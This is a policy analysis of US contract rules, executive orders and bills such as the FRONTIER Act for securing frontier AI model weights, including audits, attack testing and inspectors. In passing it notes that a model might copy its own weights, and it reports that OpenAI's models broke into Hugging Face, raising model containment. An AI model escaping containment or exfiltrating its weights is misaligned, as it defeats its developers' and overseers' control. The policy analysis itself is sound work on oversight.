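The revised clause applies when a large language model processes government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause's duties reach the whole supply chain, including developers that have no direct contract with the government. A clause on weight security could copy this strong flow-down. But the GSA clause is meant to protect the government's data, so it does not address a spy who copies the weights without touching that data. Letson and colleagues call the clause a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes an advance notice that comes before formal rulemaking.

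A second civilian proposal, published on 23 June, would require nearly every federal contractor that holds sensitive unclassified information to protect it and to report incidents within 72 hours. The government aims to finalise the rule by the end of 2026. Secureframe notes that contractors would vouch for their own compliance, without an outside assessment.

Federal staff usually reach an AI model over the internet, which makes it a cloud service, so it generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP. The developer can seek authorisation for its own service or sell the model through a cloud provider that already has it. In August 2025 GSA announced that FedRAMP would prioritise AI chat services for federal workers. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1521 of the defence act sets mandatory time limits for the officials who run the Pentagon's separate authorisation process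 for cloud services. Both changes are meant to get services to users faster.

FedRAMP's requirements depend on how much a breach would harm the government, not on how dangerous the model would be if stolen. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore qualify with modest protection if agencies used it only to draft routine letters. RAND's proposed version has the same weakness, because it would also set the security level by how the government uses the model.

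### False statements about security

Self-assessment has more force in a federal contract than in a voluntary policy, because a company that lies about its security to get paid may violate the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The law covers companies that knew a statement was false and those that recklessly ignored the truth. An employee can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

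In June 2026 LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations over two Navy contracts. The government alleged that the company had failed to put required security controls in place between May 2021 and March 2025. Pentagon assessors had given it a score of -170. The case settled without a trial, so it does not show how a court would have ruled.

The potential liability on a large government contract might worry a frontier developer. If a developer lied about its security to win a $200 million contract and a court counted the whole price as the government's loss, triple damages would come to $600 million. The developer would argue that the loss was much smaller because the government had received a working model. By comparison, California's maximum penalty for breaking a published security framework is $1 million per violation.

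NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* argues that the suspension of outside assessments makes accurate self-assessment more important, because each signed confirmation is a statement to the government. It is right about the legal risk, but a lawsuit still depends on someone discovering that the statement was false. In the LOGZONE case, Pentagon assessors examined the company, and the Justice Department's announcement mentioned no whistleblower. Fewer inspections will probably mean fewer cases of this kind.

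As under the state laws, a false statement about which security controls a company uses would be easier to prove than one about which attackers those controls would stop. If a company said its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service, the government would have to show that the company knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the evidence. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring an independent mock attack and an accurate report of the result.

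The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court emphasised in 2016. If officials knew that a developer's security was weak and kept buying its model, the developer could cite those purchases as evidence that the security terms were not important to the government.

### Which copies of the weights are covered

Most federal contract rules cover only the systems that serve the government, but a developer keeps copies of its weights in several places, and a thief can target the least protected copy.

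The defence certification scheme applies to systems that handle government information, and to any systems that protect those systems or are not isolated from them. A developer can therefore put its Pentagon service on a separate network and leave its main training cluster outside the assessment. The weights of an ordinary commercial model also do not normally count as protected information. The Department of War's *About CMMC* defines this as information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses on its behalf, and that must be safeguarded by law. The weights of a model trained further on military data might count. The scheme also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, and a developer could argue that a standard subscription qualifies.

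FedRAMP has a similar limit. If a cloud provider hosts a model in its authorised government data centre, the copy there may be well protected while the developer's original remains on less secure servers. Classified work is subject to stricter rules, including a facility clearance for the company, but these rules mainly protect the places and systems that hold classified material.

Section 1513 is the exception because it covers every component involved in developing a system that the Pentagon acquires, and it expressly includes the contractors that do the development. The Pentagon could use it to write a rule for the training cluster as well as the finished product. This broader coverage is the section's most important feature, because an attacker who wants the weights has no reason to prefer the government's copy to the developer's.

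Two gaps would remain even then. First, the section does not cover a developer's most capable internal model if the Pentagon never acquires it, unless the developer used that model to build the one it sold. Second, the section covers companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon but does not mention subcontractors. A developer that sold only through a cloud provider could argue that it had no such agreement, so the new procurement rule would need a flow-down clause like GSA's.

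### Can a developer walk away?

A contract binds only a company that wants the business, and one Pentagon contract is probably worth less to a leading developer than freedom from costly security rules. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that would be 2% of one year's revenue even if the Pentagon paid it all at once. It would also cover only a small part of the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres, which Nevo put at tens of billions of dollars.

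Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude, not over security. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim, made during a lawsuit, that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract.

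The government's strongest threat is therefore to a developer's sales to other customers. The supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon bar the use of Claude in defence work, including by its contractors (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A security rule could work the same way. If defence contractors could use only models whose developers had reached SL4, a developer that refused to comply would lose sales to every company that wanted its model for Pentagon work.

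The courts have limited this pressure. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one of them was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from any business with the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore restrict what contractors use for defence work, but for now it cannot stop them from dealing with Anthropic on other work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

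The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing some military functions. The same reasoning might support action against a developer whose poor security let a foreign spy tamper with a model the Pentagon relied on. It applies less well to theft without tampering, because the Pentagon's own copy would keep working. A contract clause or procurement rule specifically requiring weight security would be a safer legal basis.

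When the government excludes a developer, it also gives up the power to set terms for that developer. Section 1513 covers only companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, so a developer that has lost all its defence business would have no security duty under the section, however dangerous its models were.

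## Federal orders and bills of 2026

Congress could fill the gaps that contracts leave by requiring security from every frontier developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. The leading proposal of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would let a federal official write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, which would have to cover how they protect model weights. The bill does not specify which attackers developers must stop, so its effect would depend largely on how far the official's rules could go. President Trump had already chosen a voluntary approach for the executive branch.

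### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't require developers to guard their model weights.

The order requires officials to develop a classified method for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary for developers, who can ask the government whether a model qualifies and can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

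The order provides for cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements when the government gets access to a model, but sets none for the developer's own copies, which the company holds for much longer.

Classifying the tests is reasonable, because a public version could show attackers what the government considers possible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own, but criticises the order's lack of transparency and accountability. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

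Congress could still use this work by requiring stronger protection for the weights of any model that the National Security Agency designates. The duty would then depend on what a thief could do with the model rather than on how much computation was used to train it.

Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or other advance approval for developing or releasing AI models. This limits officials' powers under section 3, but not under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

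The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents the order as continuing the government's reliance on voluntary evaluation and existing powers. It also describes a shift in federal policy from making AI behave safely to protecting it from outside threats. Theft of model weights is one of those threats, but the order leaves companies to defend against it themselves.

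### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have had to publish and follow a framework that covered the cybersecurity of model weights. The Government Accountability Office would also have reported on whether existing protections for weights were sufficient. The Commerce Department could set "minimum quality standards", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), but the summary mentions no class of attacker.

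On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the part on frontier AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
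|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Who needs a licensed assessor | The same companies | Only those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
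| Office in charge | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no money authorised |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| State laws it would override | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

The new thresholds would cover some companies that the draft would have missed, because a developer can spend billions of dollars before it earns much. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so one that had spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would need no framework, however capable its model.

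### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's approach in several respects. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that includes information on how the company secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This covers models that only the developer's staff can use. It also seems to cover a model that copies its own weights out of the company, since the clause doesn't specify who makes the transfer.

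Unlike California's law, the bill requires the Under Secretary for AI Security to issue rules "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment. The rules must address every subject that a framework has to cover, including weight security, and the Under Secretary must review them at least once a year. Annual reviews would suit a standard based on an attacker class.

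#### Audits and assessments

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. The rules for auditors closely follow those in Illinois, so the auditor would not need experience in cybersecurity.

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate, so following a weak framework would not be enough. An IVO could subcontract some of this work to specialists, such as a firm that stages mock attacks, but the bill does not require such attacks.

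The IVO would judge adequacy by whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion, and poor security creates a 10% chance that someone steals it and causes $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model would pass, even if spending $1 billion on security would have removed most of the risk. Under a better test, the developer would fail if it had left out security measures that were worth their cost.

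Under the bill, a developer that redacts its published framework would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, which California does not require. The bill is unclear about how much of the annual audit report the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted report, while another seems to require an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. The Under Secretary could demand the full IVO reports.

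#### Reporting a theft

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The definition includes any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident the bill covers don't require any harm. A developer would therefore have to report a theft by a spy who copied its model and used it quietly, which the state laws do not require. The duty would apply to all frontier developers, including those too small to need a framework.

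#### Penalties and emergency orders

As in California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but here each day of a continuing violation clearly counts as a separate one, so a weakness that breached the law for 100 days could cost a company up to $100 million. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in to receive reports could also ask a court to order compliance.

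The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that resembles suspending a licence. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the secretary can renew. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

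An order can depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so the secretary could forbid a company to use a model internally until it had isolated the servers holding the weights. The secretary would first have to show that catastrophe was close. The secretary might be able to show this if criminals were already inside the network and the model could help them build a weapon, but ordinary weak security would probably not be enough.

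The bill also leaves a gap for models that nobody is using. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions "storage" of a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. A company could argue that the secretary has no power over an idle copy on a badly protected server, although a thief could take that copy as easily as any other.

The bill would make this power the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. But the stated reason for that letter was the risk of foreign military use, which a future secretary could argue is a different ground.

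### How an SL4 rule could work

Suppose the July text became law on 1 March 2027, and the Under Secretary wanted developers to withstand the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies, the class of attacker RAND assigns to SL4.

#### Writing the rule

The rules would be due by 28 August 2027, after the Under Secretary had published a proposal and considered public comments. The Under Secretary could begin with RAND's 2024 description of the attacker, which was roughly 100 people with varied skills, working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, with a state's existing infrastructure behind them. The rule could then say:

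*A framework must set out how the developer will prevent such an attacker from copying the nonpublic weights of any model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. It must give a date by which the defences will be in place, and provide for an independent mock attack every year.*

This would leave the choice of defences to the developer, as a design basis threat does. The date is important because no developer is yet known to have reached SL4. The bill does not mention testing, and the mock attack would make up for that.

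#### Checking compliance

Developers would have to publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028. Suppose a company promised in its framework to meet the standard by the end of 2028 and to install hardware that limits how fast data can leave its servers. It could redact the technical details from the public copy, but the Under Secretary would receive them.

The company would also have to hire its first auditor by 1 March 2028. The auditor could easily check whether the hardware was there. It would be much harder to decide whether an intelligence agency could still steal the weights, and for that the auditor would depend heavily on the mock attack.

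The IVO would come later, because a very large developer has a year to hire one after the first suitable IVO receives a licence. If that licence were issued on 1 December 2027, the developer could wait until 1 December 2028, and the first report might not be due until June 2029, more than two years after the bill became law. Frontier developers would release several generations of models in that time.

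#### Enforcing it

If the company had promised the hardware by 31 December 2028 and installed it 60 days late, it would have violated its own framework. The attorney general could seek up to $60 million and a court order.

The case would be weaker if the company had never promised the hardware, or if its framework had aimed only at SL3. The company would then have failed to meet the Under Secretary's rule, but the penalty clause covers violations of section 4 of the bill, and the power to make rules is in section 3. Section 4 lists what a framework must contain but does not say that it must meet those rules, so the company could argue that nobody had the power to fine it.

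A court might reject this argument because accepting it would make the minimum requirements almost pointless. Still, Congress should settle the question itself by adding a few words to section 4 that require frameworks to comply with the rules.

#### Challenging it in court

A developer could sue when the Under Secretary published the rule, without waiting for a fine. Its best argument would be that the rule exceeded the statute. The bill authorises minimum requirements "for frontier AI frameworks", and a framework must include "information relating to how" the developer carries out cybersecurity. On this reading, the Under Secretary can decide what the framework must explain, but not how strong the defences must be.

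The government would argue that the bill requires developers to implement a framework, which it defines as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Minimum requirements for such protocols could reasonably specify how much protection they must provide. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers the storage of models, which suggests that Congress had theft in mind.

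The developer seems to have the slightly better argument. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court also expects clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic significance. To meet SL4, developers would probably have to rebuild parts of their data centres and accept slower research, so a court might well want clearer words than "minimum requirements".

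The developer could also argue that the rule covered risks outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. To meet that definition, an incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or evading control, and it must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A foreign state's theft of a model to help its own companies compete would not qualify. The Under Secretary could weaken this argument by applying SL4 only to models that could contribute to an incident that meets the definition, as the example does.

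A final objection would be that the Under Secretary lacked enough evidence to choose SL4, since RAND's experts disagreed about what it requires. This objection is weaker against a rule that names the attacker, because the government would not have to prove that a particular list of controls works. It would still have to explain why developers should expect such attackers and how they could comply by the deadline.

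A weaker rule would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge. The Under Secretary could require every framework to name the strongest attacker that its defences should stop, describe the evidence and explain any decision to aim below SL4. These details are plainly "information relating to how" a company secures its weights. Once a developer had named an attacker, it would have to comply with its own statement. It could still name a weak attacker, but a very large developer would then have to defend that choice to its IVO.

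Congress could settle most of these questions by expressly authorising the Under Secretary to require protection of nonpublic weights against specified classes of attacker. Without such a clause, litigation over an SL4 rule might last years.

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that these laws included the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on labelling AI-generated content.

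The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law, but permanently. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" makes it unclear whether existing laws would survive, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" conflicting laws, which suggests that existing ones would lose their effect.

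None of the three areas clearly includes a direct duty to protect model weights, so California could argue that it may still require developers to withstand a criminal gang. But it could not require outside checks on whether they did, because the bill reserves to the federal government any assessment "by a person other than its developer" that relates to catastrophic risk. This seems to rule out state inspectors as well as private auditors. States could therefore set a standard but would have no good way to find out whether companies met it.

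Giving up state audits might be worthwhile for a strong federal standard. But under the July bill as it stands, states would definitely lose powers, while the federal standard would depend on what an Under Secretary wrote and what the courts allowed.

### The November revisions

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update adds an Office of AI Security and corrective orders, which would require a developer to fix a problem.

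Corrective orders would fill a large gap in the July text. If an IVO found that a company stored its weights badly, the company would have to describe its planned response, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill did not clearly require the company to fix anything. The government could take stronger action only if the company had also breached another duty, such as the duty to follow its framework, or if catastrophe was imminent.

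The effect of this power on weight security will depend on its wording. If officials can specify an attacker and issue an order whenever a developer's defences would not stop it, they could bring developers up to SL4 one at a time. A power to correct only breaches of a developer's own framework would do little if that framework set too low a standard.

The new office addresses a criticism of the July bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. The bill gave the Under Secretary about half a year to write most of the rules, but no special power to hire experts and little ability to charge fees. The Commerce Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The post doubts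 that this would work better than giving the job to CAISI, even though CAISI had recently lost important staff.

These complaints are particularly serious for security because the necessary experts are rare and AI companies can pay them far more than the government usually does. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. An Office of AI Security would need a similar power, and a budget, to do its job properly.

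### Supporters and critics

Groups that want stronger AI regulation mostly thought the July bill was better than the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its auditing provisions. Purser still wanted some changes.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override of state laws and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. ARI is right that the second is a serious omission. An employee could report stolen weights, because the bill would let members of the public report critical incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary. But the bill doesn't protect that employee from being sacked, and the reporting channel doesn't cover a developer that has weak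 defences but has not yet had an incident.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could also help with weight security, since a model that can escape from a test environment might be able to copy its own weights.

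In October, Politico published Anthropic's own alternative, a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act without first going to court, and the developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one followed.

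Requiring court approval would protect companies from a secretary who used the power to punish them, and Anthropic has recently had disputes with the government. But waiting for approval could also cause delay in an emergency. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. None of the reported terms would require developers to reach any security level, including SL4, which Anthropic itself recommends.

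Supporters of free markets make a different objection. Trump warned against "overly burdensome regulation" in his June order, and the American Enterprise Institute's case against prescriptive rules would apply to a fixed list of controls for SL4. That case is weaker against a rule that only describes the attacker, especially if officials review the description every year.

### The other proposals and their progress

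Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more radical bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. The bill would leave fewer dangerous new models to steal, but it does not set a security level for existing models, which a thief could still copy during a pause.

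In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill from Obernolte that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A permanent CAISI could help write a security standard, but another body would have to make it binding.

| Proposal | Would it set a security level for weights? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
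| Executive Order 14409 | No | In force |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | No, it concerns the agency's legal basis and funding | Approved by a House committee |
| Great American AI Act | No, but it asks whether present protection is sufficient | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier AI provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Not in the text, but the Under Secretary might do so by rule | Not passed; under revision |
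| Anthropic's draft | Not in its reported terms | Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clause on state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not in its reported terms | Introduced, not passed |

In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

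Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature. He has already signed the defence act, whose section 1513 directs the government to set security standards for model weights.

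## Who could inspect, against what standard and with what clearances

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's security is adequate, but the Act does not specify what they should look for. The most detailed public criteria are in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026 and updated in June.

### What an inspector would check

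The draft adapts SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, which sorts more than a thousand controls and refinements into 20 families, such as physical protection, staff vetting and supply chains. NIST calls an adaptation for a particular use an "overlay". The draft SL5 overlay has 43 controls in 10 families.

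Building on NIST's catalogue is practical because FedRAMP's assessors already work with it. An earlier version, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, started from the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle Secret information. That standard adds several layers to FedRAMP's High requirements, so even the starting point was stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule.

The draft is deliberately incomplete. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to arrange, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This order is sensible because a company can change its software in a week. However, a site could meet all 43 controls and still lose its weights through a badly configured program. The draft also identifies where private protection may not be enough and the government may have to help.

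NIST is writing its own AI overlays for more ordinary users, but does not require anyone to use them. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the "moderate" set of controls, one step below High. For SL4, the level a law could most plausibly require soon, an inspector would probably have to use RAND's 2024 list, which RAND did not design for checking compliance.

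Even a complete list of controls would need an attack test alongside it. An inspector might correctly confirm that a device limits how fast data can leave the servers holding the weights, but a mock attacker might then discover a maintenance connection, left by engineers, that bypasses the device and would let a thief take the weights. A list also covers each control separately, whereas a skilled attacker combines small weaknesses, and its drafters cannot include defences against methods they have not thought of.

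Checking the controls first still saves money, because an expensive team of attackers should not spend its time finding basic faults, such as a door that does not lock. NRC inspectors likewise walked through a nuclear site before designing its force-on-force exercise.

The developer can avoid putting real weights at risk in the test by having testers try to extract a dummy file of the same size, stored on the same servers under the same access rules.

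### How much of the test needs classified intelligence

An SL3 test imitates criminals, whose methods are well documented, so testers can run it without classified information. An SL4 or SL5 test has to imitate an intelligence service, and the US government classifies much of what it knows about such services. Testers can partly work around this by giving the mock attackers what a state might have obtained secretly.

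| What a state might use | What testers can do openly | What only classified intelligence can add |
|---|---|---|
| A large team and budget | Use RAND's published figures | Whether current operations exceed them |
| Software flaws unknown to the manufacturer | Give the mock attackers control of one server, as if they had used such a flaw | Which flaws a particular state has |
| Tampered hardware | Install a rigged device and see whether anyone notices | Which suppliers or products a state has compromised |
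| A recruited employee | Ask a member of staff to play the part | Whom a foreign service has approached |
| Eavesdropping on stray electronic signals | Measure the signals with commercial equipment | What a state's equipment can pick up |

The second row describes a common method called "assumed breach", which tests whether the remaining layers of defence hold once an attacker is inside, without anyone having to reveal a secret flaw. With this method, a reasonable SL4 test could be mostly unclassified, using intelligence to choose which scenarios to run first. SL5 is harder to test because its attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public, so an uncleared team can only guess what to simulate.

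Secrecy can also hinder repairs. If a government team breaks in through a secret flaw in a network switch, its report will probably be classified, and the engineer who maintains the switch may not be cleared to read it.

Nuclear regulation offers one way to reduce the need for clearances. The NRC shares the details of the design basis threat as "Safeguards Information", a restricted category that people can see without a clearance. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC the power to restrict this material, so an AI regulator would need a similar clause in its own statute. The intelligence agencies would also have to agree to write a version of the threat that left out their sources.

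### Getting a company and its staff cleared

A company needs a facility clearance to access anything more secret. A federal agency, or a company that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor it and show that it has a legitimate need for classified information, usually a contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the industrial security programme, then examines the company. The company's key managers must also get personnel clearances.

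A developer that does no classified work would have no obvious sponsor for a clearance. Congress could solve this by letting the AI regulator sponsor every company it inspects. The Department of Homeland Security has also sponsored clearances for individuals who protect critical infrastructure but have no classified contract. That might be enough to brief a developer's head of security, but not to run a classified test on the developer's premises.

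DCSA also looks for "foreign ownership, control or influence". A company's disclosures must include any foreign holder of 5% or more of its voting shares. A company with foreign investors can still be cleared. If an investor is small and has no right to a board seat, a resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough, whereas a foreign parent company may have to hand its voting rights to cleared Americans. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, so DCSA would have foreign stakes to review, but minority stakes are usually manageable.

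In early 2025 a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, although officials can grant interim access sooner. A developer can replace its leading model in less than eight months, so if a law introduced classified testing, the clearance process would need to start well before the first test.

Clearing foreign staff is the hardest problem. Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can get a "limited access authorisation", but officials grant it sparingly and never above Secret. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers and engineers, some of whom may run the systems that a classified test would examine.

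A developer could keep a small cleared team to read classified intelligence and turn it into ordinary instructions for uncleared staff. An uncleared engineer could follow an instruction to replace certain switches by Friday without learning how anyone knew they were unsafe. The arrangement fails when the instruction itself would reveal the secret, as with an order to suspend a named employee. It also depends on the rest of the staff trusting orders that nobody will explain.

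A facility clearance is also weak evidence that a company secures its model weights, because the programme protects only classified information. A company can hold a clearance without keeping any classified material at its own offices.

The inspectors would need clearances too. An IVO without one could run only the unclassified part of a test. To get one, it would need a sponsor and a foreign-ownership review, like any other applicant. This would be awkward for some of the best private evaluators, such as Apollo Research, which began in London.

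### Which bodies could do the inspecting

| Body | Relevant strengths | Power over a private developer now | Main weakness as an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Knows frontier models and already works with developers | None; testing is voluntary | Few staff, who test models rather than data centres |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Knows how states break into networks | None over a company's ordinary systems | Secretive, and has its own uses for software flaws |
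| DCSA | Inspects about 10,000 cleared companies | Only over companies with a facility clearance | Looks at classified work, not frontier training |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Cleared experts in weapons, hardware and physical security | None over AI security | Some laboratories are developers' partners |
| Licensed IVOs | Could pay market salaries for specialists | None until Congress passes a law | Do not exist yet, and developers would hire them |
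| UK AI Security Institute | Strong technical staff | None; works by agreement | Belongs to a foreign government and mostly tests models |

CAISI is the usual candidate because it already tests frontier models, but it has no right to enter a developer's premises. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government can still press developers to take part in its voluntary tests through contracts, research funding and export controls. Outsiders cannot easily assess the framework for these tests, however. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

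CAISI's independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An inspector close to the White House might go easy on a favoured company or look harder for faults in one the president dislikes. Developers could reasonably worry about this after the government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026.

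The NSA would be much better at designing a state-level attack. But it collects undisclosed software flaws for its own operations, so it may have a reason not to tell a developer how its team got in. Foreign customers might also hesitate to send data to a company whose network the NSA regularly enters. The NSA would be more useful advising the inspector than inspecting developers itself.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has the most experience inspecting companies. It rates their security and can invalidate a facility clearance, which stops a company from winning new classified work. To inspect frontier developers, it would need staff with different technical skills and an inspection power that does not depend on classified contracts.

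The Energy Department may have the most relevant experience. It sets a design basis threat for its nuclear weapons sites, which hold things that a foreign state would want to steal, and an office independent of the sites' managers inspects their security and stages mock attacks. The department's laboratories have links with industry that would need watching. For example, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

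Private assessors could eventually fill the staffing gap. *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says that IVOs would have access to unredacted material, which most outsiders do not get. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, found that the proposals relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. A security assessor also needs people who can attack a data centre, and an organisation that is good at measuring model capabilities may have none.

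The UK institute would have little reason to inspect buildings in Texas. Agreements between the two governments may let British staff see some American secrets, but not those the United States reserves for its own citizens.

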